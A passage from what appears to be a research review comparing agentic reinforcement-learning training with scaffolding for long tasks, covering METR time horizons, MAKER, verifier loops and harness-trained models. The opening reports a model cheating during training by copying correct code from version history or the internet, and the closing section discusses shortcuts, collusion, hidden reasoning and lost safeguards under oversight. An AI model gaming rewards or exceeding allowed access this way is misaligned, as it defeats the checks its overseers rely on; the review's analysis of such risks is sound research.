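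Much of the work was finding tasks the model could learn from. He and colleagues ran the starting model four times on each candidate task and dropped those it always solved, since every attempt would get the same reward. They kept about 5,000 tasks with mixed results and added 1,000 that the model failed all four times. During training, the model cheated by finding correct code in the project's version history or downloading it from the internet, so they hid the history and blocked most network access.

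The 14.6-point gain is larger than most of the scaffold effects above, but the models and benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. He et al. did not test the starting model in a more elaborate scaffold, so their experiment does not show whether that model could have solved the same 73 issues with a better scaffold.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also varied both the training and the scaffold, but the training was narrower. Nvidia's model was trained to write a repair when given the relevant files, and another model scored the result. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised its average score in a version of Agentless from 41.9% to 44.3%. Its score in OpenHands, which was not used in this training, rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. Switching from Agentless to OpenHands added 7.9 points before the training and 6.5 after it, so the scaffold mattered more here. But 40 to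 50 updates on a single step of the job are a weak test of what training can do. Yang and colleagues also trained the model on whole tasks inside OpenHands, with up to 200 turns per attempt. The finished model scored 50.2% in OpenHands, which does not suggest a large gain from that stage, though differences in test settings could hide one.

*CoTrace* (2026) comes closest to filling all four cells with agentic training. It improves a model and its scaffold together on command-line tasks. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, so it also tests whether the training carries over to another kind of work.

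| Model | In mini-SWE-agent | In the scaffold adopted for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| After supervised training | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

Scaffolding alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 2.0. Together they added 6.3, more than the sum of the two, which could mean that the trained model made better use of its scaffold. But each model had its own adopted scaffold, so part of the extra gain may come from the trained model's scaffold being better. The differences are also small, with the starting model in its adopted scaffold beating the trained model in the minimal one by just two issues. On this evidence, scaffolding and training are about equally valuable and neither replaces the other, but the experiment tested work outside the training domain, where training should help least.

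### Whether training carries over to another scaffold

In mini-SWE-agent, the supervised model in *CoTrace* scored 10 points lower than the starting model and stopped without submitting a repair in 155 of its 300 attempts. In its adopted scaffold, this happened only 64 times, and the score recovered to 35.0%. The model had evidently kept much of its ability to repair software but had trouble working in an unfamiliar scaffold.

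*CoTrace* also tested its models on 89 command-line tasks in the baseline scaffold. The starting model solved 18.7 tasks on average, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved only about one more. Most of the benefit of training was lost without the scaffold that accompanied it.

*Orchard* (2026) found an even stronger dependence on the scaffold in models trained on recorded trajectories. These models solved between 53.5% and 57.9% of software issues in the scaffold used for training, but between 19.0% and 28.0% when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent or the reverse. They had learned the training scaffold's format for tool calls and layout of results along with the task.

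Training with several scaffolds reduces the problem. *Harness-S* (2026) used related scaffolds to rescue attempts that failed in the main one. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model still outperformed rival versions in two outside scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenClaw, though it scored lower there than in its training scaffold. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports better transfer to unfamiliar scaffolds, and finds that the benefit depends on how researchers choose the training scaffolds, not just on their variety. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) tries to separate skill at the task from skill at operating the interface. In *What Does Multi-Harness RL Learn?*, Le and colleagues (2026) study how credit and skills carry over between scaffolds.

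This dependence complicates the comparison of training with scaffolding. A model trained in the minimal scaffold has an advantage there that is unrelated to long tasks. If the scaffold is unfamiliar, the test can understate the model's skill. A fair experiment would test both models in the training scaffold and in scaffolds that neither has seen. Commercial agents raise the same issue. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, and speculated that Anthropic may gain from developing the two together. METR's tie between Claude Code and a ReAct loop suggests that any such advantage does not extend to every kind of task.

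### What time horizons can and cannot show

The best-known evidence of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which combines the effects of model and scaffold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

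$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.6, the predicted success rate is 77% on 30-minute tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

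The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always solved around a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third.

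In early 2026, METR revised its time horizon estimates using more tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, so individual figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

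METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

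The trend on METR's chart can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Each point is a different model, and a lab may change the pretraining data, model size, reinforcement learning and amount of thinking per task from one model to the next. METR also chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. The chart doesn't compare the same model with and without agentic training.

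When and where progress sped up is weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no speed-up on another measure, which tested models without external tools, a setup that recent training had not emphasised, but there was too little data to rule out a change. Training would produce this pattern, but Ryan Greenblatt (2025) pointed out in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that labs had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without causing a very large jump. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025 if the scale-up went well, and the actual horizons were far shorter. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster trend will slow once reinforcement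 learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation, because labs can't keep increasing that share.

Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the measuring scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's revised figures put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60. Much of that rise was within the 2-to-30-minute range, and it happened while labs were beginning to train reasoning models.

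Forecasters have nevertheless relied heavily on agentic training and the horizon trend. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which labs train agents on increasingly demanding tasks until the agents take over AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their new argument rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. That estimate is evidence about the pace of research, but it does not separate the effect of better-trained models from that of better scaffolds.

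Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exceed what agents manage in real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for tasks inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that select tasks whose success a machine can check. Such tasks are also the easiest for labs to train on, so the trend may overstate how far training has improved long-horizon competence in general. Agents may also fall short in real work because they lack background knowledge. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire, whereas much professional work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A scaffold could supply some of that knowledge through documents and memory.

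## What scaffolds can achieve without further training, and how much of it training absorbs

The strongest claim for training is that no scaffold could match a trained agent. That claim needs testing against scaffolds that let frozen models do much more than usual. A few research groups have built such scaffolds, and others have tried to train a model to do the same work without one.

### A million steps without an error

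In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Reasoning models tested in 2025 could usually write out the moves for five or six disks but almost always failed beyond that.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a wrong move. Their scaffold, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to generate one move per call. Each prompt included a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned its move and the resulting position. The scaffold passed both to the next call, so no prompt had to include a long history.

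MAKER corrects errors by voting. It repeats each question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is then

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the chance of an error at each step by about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success. In the actual run, about one vote in a thousand was wrong, and a lead of three was enough.

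The formula assumes errors are independent. If the model usually gave the same wrong answer at some step, voting would confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, so MAKER discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER shows that accumulating errors do not always prevent a frozen model from finishing a very long task. It is much weaker evidence about research or software engineering, because people supplied the strategy and defined the steps, every step had one right answer, and a short conventional program can solve the whole puzzle. Step size also matters, because voting requires whole answers to match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, asking for 1,000 moves per call at 99% reliability per move would cost about 17,000 times as much.

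Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the execution of a plan and not the insight needed to make one. They did get promising results in preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, in which models proposed ways to split up the problem and voted on the proposals.

### Checking plans with external software

When software can recognise a correct answer, a scaffold can check answers instead of holding a vote. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a language model suggests plans, external programs check them, and the model revises its plans using the checkers' feedback. If the checkers never accept an incorrect plan, the system never returns one, though it may return no plan.

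In an early comparison with a trained reasoning model, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview alone and then with a verifier for up to ten rounds.

| Problems | o1-preview alone | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 64% | 94% |
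| Planning travel within constraints | 10% | 65% |
| Planning a trip to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% |

The block-stacking result took seven rounds. Seven independent attempts with an average success rate of 23.6% would solve at most 85% of the problems, so the verifier's feedback probably helped the model improve its plans. The quality of the model mattered too, because a verifier, like reinforcement learning, works only when the model sometimes produces a correct answer. The smaller o1-mini rose only from 0.9% to 10% on the same problems over four rounds.

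On calendar-scheduling problems, a scaffolded model outperformed a trained reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model without o1's reasoning training, solved 97% of them with a verifier and up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini alone solved 94% at about the same cost. For tasks like this, the strongest claim for training is false. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but the scaffold still has the same main limitation, which is that it needs a reliable checker. Formal puzzles have one, but conventional planning programs can also solve some of these puzzles without a language model, and one solved the standard block problems in about a tenth of a second. Engineering and research plans rarely come with software that can check in advance whether they will work.

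### Scaffolds that learn from failures

People supplied MAKER's decomposition and supply the checkers in LLM-Modulo systems. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li et al., 2026), software developed the scaffold instead. The scaffold started as code that could call a model and its tools but contained no strategy. A second model, the optimizer, read records of failed tasks and rewrote the functions involved. The system kept a series of changes only if they fixed enough failures and did not lower success on a separate set of tasks.

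The resulting scaffolds completed 44.7% to 45.3% of tasks on WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on websites, with models ranging from 4 to 120 billion parameters. An ordinary tool-calling agent using the smallest model completed only 6.7%. Since the score barely depended on the model, much of the competence probably came from the scaffolds' code.

Each scaffold is specialised for one family of tasks, and developing it requires tasks with scored results, just as reinforcement learning does. The model that optimizes the scaffold can also be stronger than the model that runs in it, in which case the code may contain competence that the weaker model could not have supplied.

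### When a scaffold can compute more than its model

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) proved that in one setting a model cannot learn to do alone what it does inside a scaffold, provided that a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

The task is to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and repeatedly queries the model about whether one point links directly to another. With *N* points, it needs at most *N*² queries, each a simple lookup. Without the scaffold, the model must read the whole network and decide after little or no written reasoning.

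The proof compares two classes of problems:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of layers, however large the input. The number of components may grow only polynomially with the input, and a component can test whether enough of its inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a language model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in this class when it answers in one pass.
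- **NL** contains the yes-or-no problems that a procedure can solve with very little memory, growing only with the logarithm of the input's size, if it may guess. The answer is yes if some series of guesses succeeds. Finding a route is in NL because the procedure can guess one link at a time and remember little more than its current position.

Finding a route is also one of the hardest problems in NL, so if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe TC0 does not contain all of NL, but nobody has proved this.

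Written reasoning does not help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because there are then few enough possible texts for a circuit to check them all in parallel. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm is about 20, whereas agents routinely write thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning can escape the limit. An agent trained to act in a loop could follow one link at a time and write down where it had been. The theorem therefore shows that a short answer cannot always replace a loop, but not that a trained agent needs more than a minimal loop.

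Gai and colleagues also trained student models to imitate transcripts from a scaffold. On competition mathematics, the scaffold had Qwen3-1.7B write 64 solutions and then combine them in groups of four until one remained, which took 85 calls in total. The scaffold reached 43.6% accuracy. A student of the same size, writing everything in one pass, levelled off at about 36%, up from about 31% before training. Training more of the student's weights made little difference, but a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

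Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller student's limited capacity, but the larger student was probably better at mathematics to begin with, so this comparison does not isolate its ability to absorb the scaffold. Their arithmetic experiment is more informative. A small model that wrote out 19 or 20 of the 20 steps matched its scaffolded version, while models trained to write only a few steps did far worse.

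These students learned by imitation, so the results do not show what reinforcement learning would have achieved. Gai and colleagues also tested the mathematics scaffold with QED-Nano, a theorem prover already trained with reinforcement learning. Versions with up to seven calls produced no clear gain, but one with 40 calls did, so a large scaffold could still help after training.

### Moving a scaffold's benefits into the weights

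In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) had more success getting a model to absorb a scaffold. They developed a specialized scaffold for each of three kinds of work. As Qwen3.5-9B worked in a minimal scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every proposed action, using guidance adapted from the specialized scaffold, and replaced the poor ones. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the corrected runs and removed both the reviewer and the specialized scaffold.

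| Model and scaffold | Spreadsheets | Using several apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, minimal scaffold | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Starting model, special scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained model, minimal scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

On average, the trained models did about as well as the starting model in its special scaffolds. Their lead of 2.6 points is too small to mean much, because it comes from single runs on at most 100 test items per domain. The last row covers three separately trained models. A single model trained on all three kinds of work averaged 35.8%.

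The exception was chemistry, where the trained model was still well behind the scaffold. That scaffold supplied knowledge of reactions and code for checking molecules, which are harder for a model to learn through training than a habit such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it.

Ye and colleagues used the chemistry tasks to test whether the student had improved simply by learning from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The student reached 30% with reviews guided by the scaffold, compared with 11% with reviews that lacked this guidance and 12% when it imitated GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs.

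Harness-Zero also uses imitation, so it does not show that rewarding the final result would teach a model the same habits. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) included reinforcement learning in its comparison, though on problems that need only one answer. Qwen3-8B by itself classified 30.1% of chemical reactions correctly. A scaffold that retrieved similar labelled examples and checked a draft answer raised this to 79.0%.

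Reinforcement learning without the scaffold reached 90.0%. Training the model to imitate the answers it would give with the scaffold reached 90.8%, but putting the scaffold back lowered that to 83.6%. On this task, training more than replaced the scaffold, and reinforcement learning with a simple reward worked about as well as imitation.

Zhao, Ma and Zhang also point out that training can teach a model a way of working, such as planning before solving, but can't put live access to the outside world into its weights. An agent that has learned when to search still needs a search tool.

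### Training inside the deployed scaffold

Developers increasingly train a model inside the scaffold that its users will run. He et al. call this approach "harnessed agentic RL" and used it to raise a small model's software-repair score. The scaffold controls the loop as it would for a user, while a program between the scaffold and the model records every prompt and response. When the task ends, every recorded response receives the final reward.

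The scaffold's internal workings can affect what the model learns. If the scaffold summarises the history or starts a subagent, one attempt produces several training records. Differences in how software splits text into tokens can have the same effect. In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of attempts produced a single record.

Suppose a successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and produces three records, while a failed one earns 0 and produces one record. The average reward is 1/2 over attempts but 3/4 over records, so the success looks closer to average only because the scaffold split it into more records. He et al. therefore recommend averaging over attempts, though some other training systems average over records.

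In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit depends on the training scaffold. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. The model first imitated successful runs by a stronger model and then received reinforcement learning. The table gives the trained model's success rate in three scaffolds, of which ZeroClaw is the simplest.

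| Scaffold during the test | Before training | Trained in ZeroClaw only | Trained in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% | 46.0% | 48.5% |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% | 14.7% | 20.9% |
| Codex | 12.2% | 16.8% | 32.5% |

Before training, the model did much worse in the two elaborate scaffolds, which were also harder to equip with the benchmark's own tools. Training in ZeroClaw improved performance in Codex a little, but training that included Codex improved it far more, so much of the gain in Codex was evidently skill at using that kind of scaffold. For the model trained in all three scaffolds, reinforcement learning added 11.4 points in Codex and 4.0 in ZeroClaw on top of the gains from imitation.

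For an agent trained this way, nobody can cleanly separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Reinforcement learning also made the model check its own work more often and recover from errors better. Error recovery remained its weakest skill, though, so the large gains in error repair that Zhu and colleagues found may not extend to every kind of task.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that today's agents lack something more basic, the ability to improve through experience after deployment, as a new employee does. He calls this ability, known as continual learning, "a huge bottleneck" in the subtitle of *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025).

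In a December 2025 essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used this point to object to how the labs use reinforcement learning. Labs were paying for training environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent, since people don't have to rehearse with every piece of software they might need.

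Scaffolds face a similar objection. A memory file lets an agent keep facts from one day to the next, but the agent keeps only what it wrote down and has to interpret its notes again each time. Li and colleagues' scaffolds come closer to learning from experience because they turn failures into lasting code, but they learned from scored practice tasks and stopped changing before the final test.

Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that models trained on particular skills become good enough at AI research to help invent continual learning. Patel's own forecast has since moved in this direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that superintelligence had seemed "at least the better part of a decade" away earlier in the year. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts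 in every field by 2030, and progress in areas where answers can be checked was a major reason.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, Patel still maintained that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. The new forecast requires only that AI research can be automated before models gain those abilities.

### Whether scaffolded steps are easier to inspect

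The choice between training and scaffolding also matters for AI safety. Training that rewards only outcomes can reinforce shortcuts, such as the cheating in He and colleagues' training runs. Process-based oversight instead evaluates how a system does its work, and a scaffold that divides the work into small steps gives people more chances to notice shortcuts and stop them.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that each call in MAKER is easier to audit and confine because it sees only a small part of the problem and has a narrow purpose. They add that collusion would be harder among separate agents working on single steps, and that using small models avoids some of the risks of powerful ones.

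The main reply is that readable steps may not reveal the model's reasoning. When Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1 with a verifier, they could read every plan and criticism, but OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, so they could not tell how o1 used the criticism. Even visible reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

This reply is weak when someone can check each step by its result. For example, an auditor can confirm that a Towers of Hanoi move is correct without knowing why the model chose it. But there is no simple way to check a decision about which source to trust or which experiment to abandon, and a series of steps that each look reasonable can still add up to a harmful plan.

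Training inside the scaffold further weakens the case for inspection. The final reward reinforces the messages passed between the scaffold's parts, so those messages may come to help the system succeed at the task more than they help a human reader understand it. Absorbing a scaffold into the weights can also remove safeguards, because a check written in code runs every time its condition is met, but a trained behaviour may not. Ye and colleagues' trained models reproduced a behaviour 82% of the time on average on tasks where the starting model showed it only inside the special scaffold.
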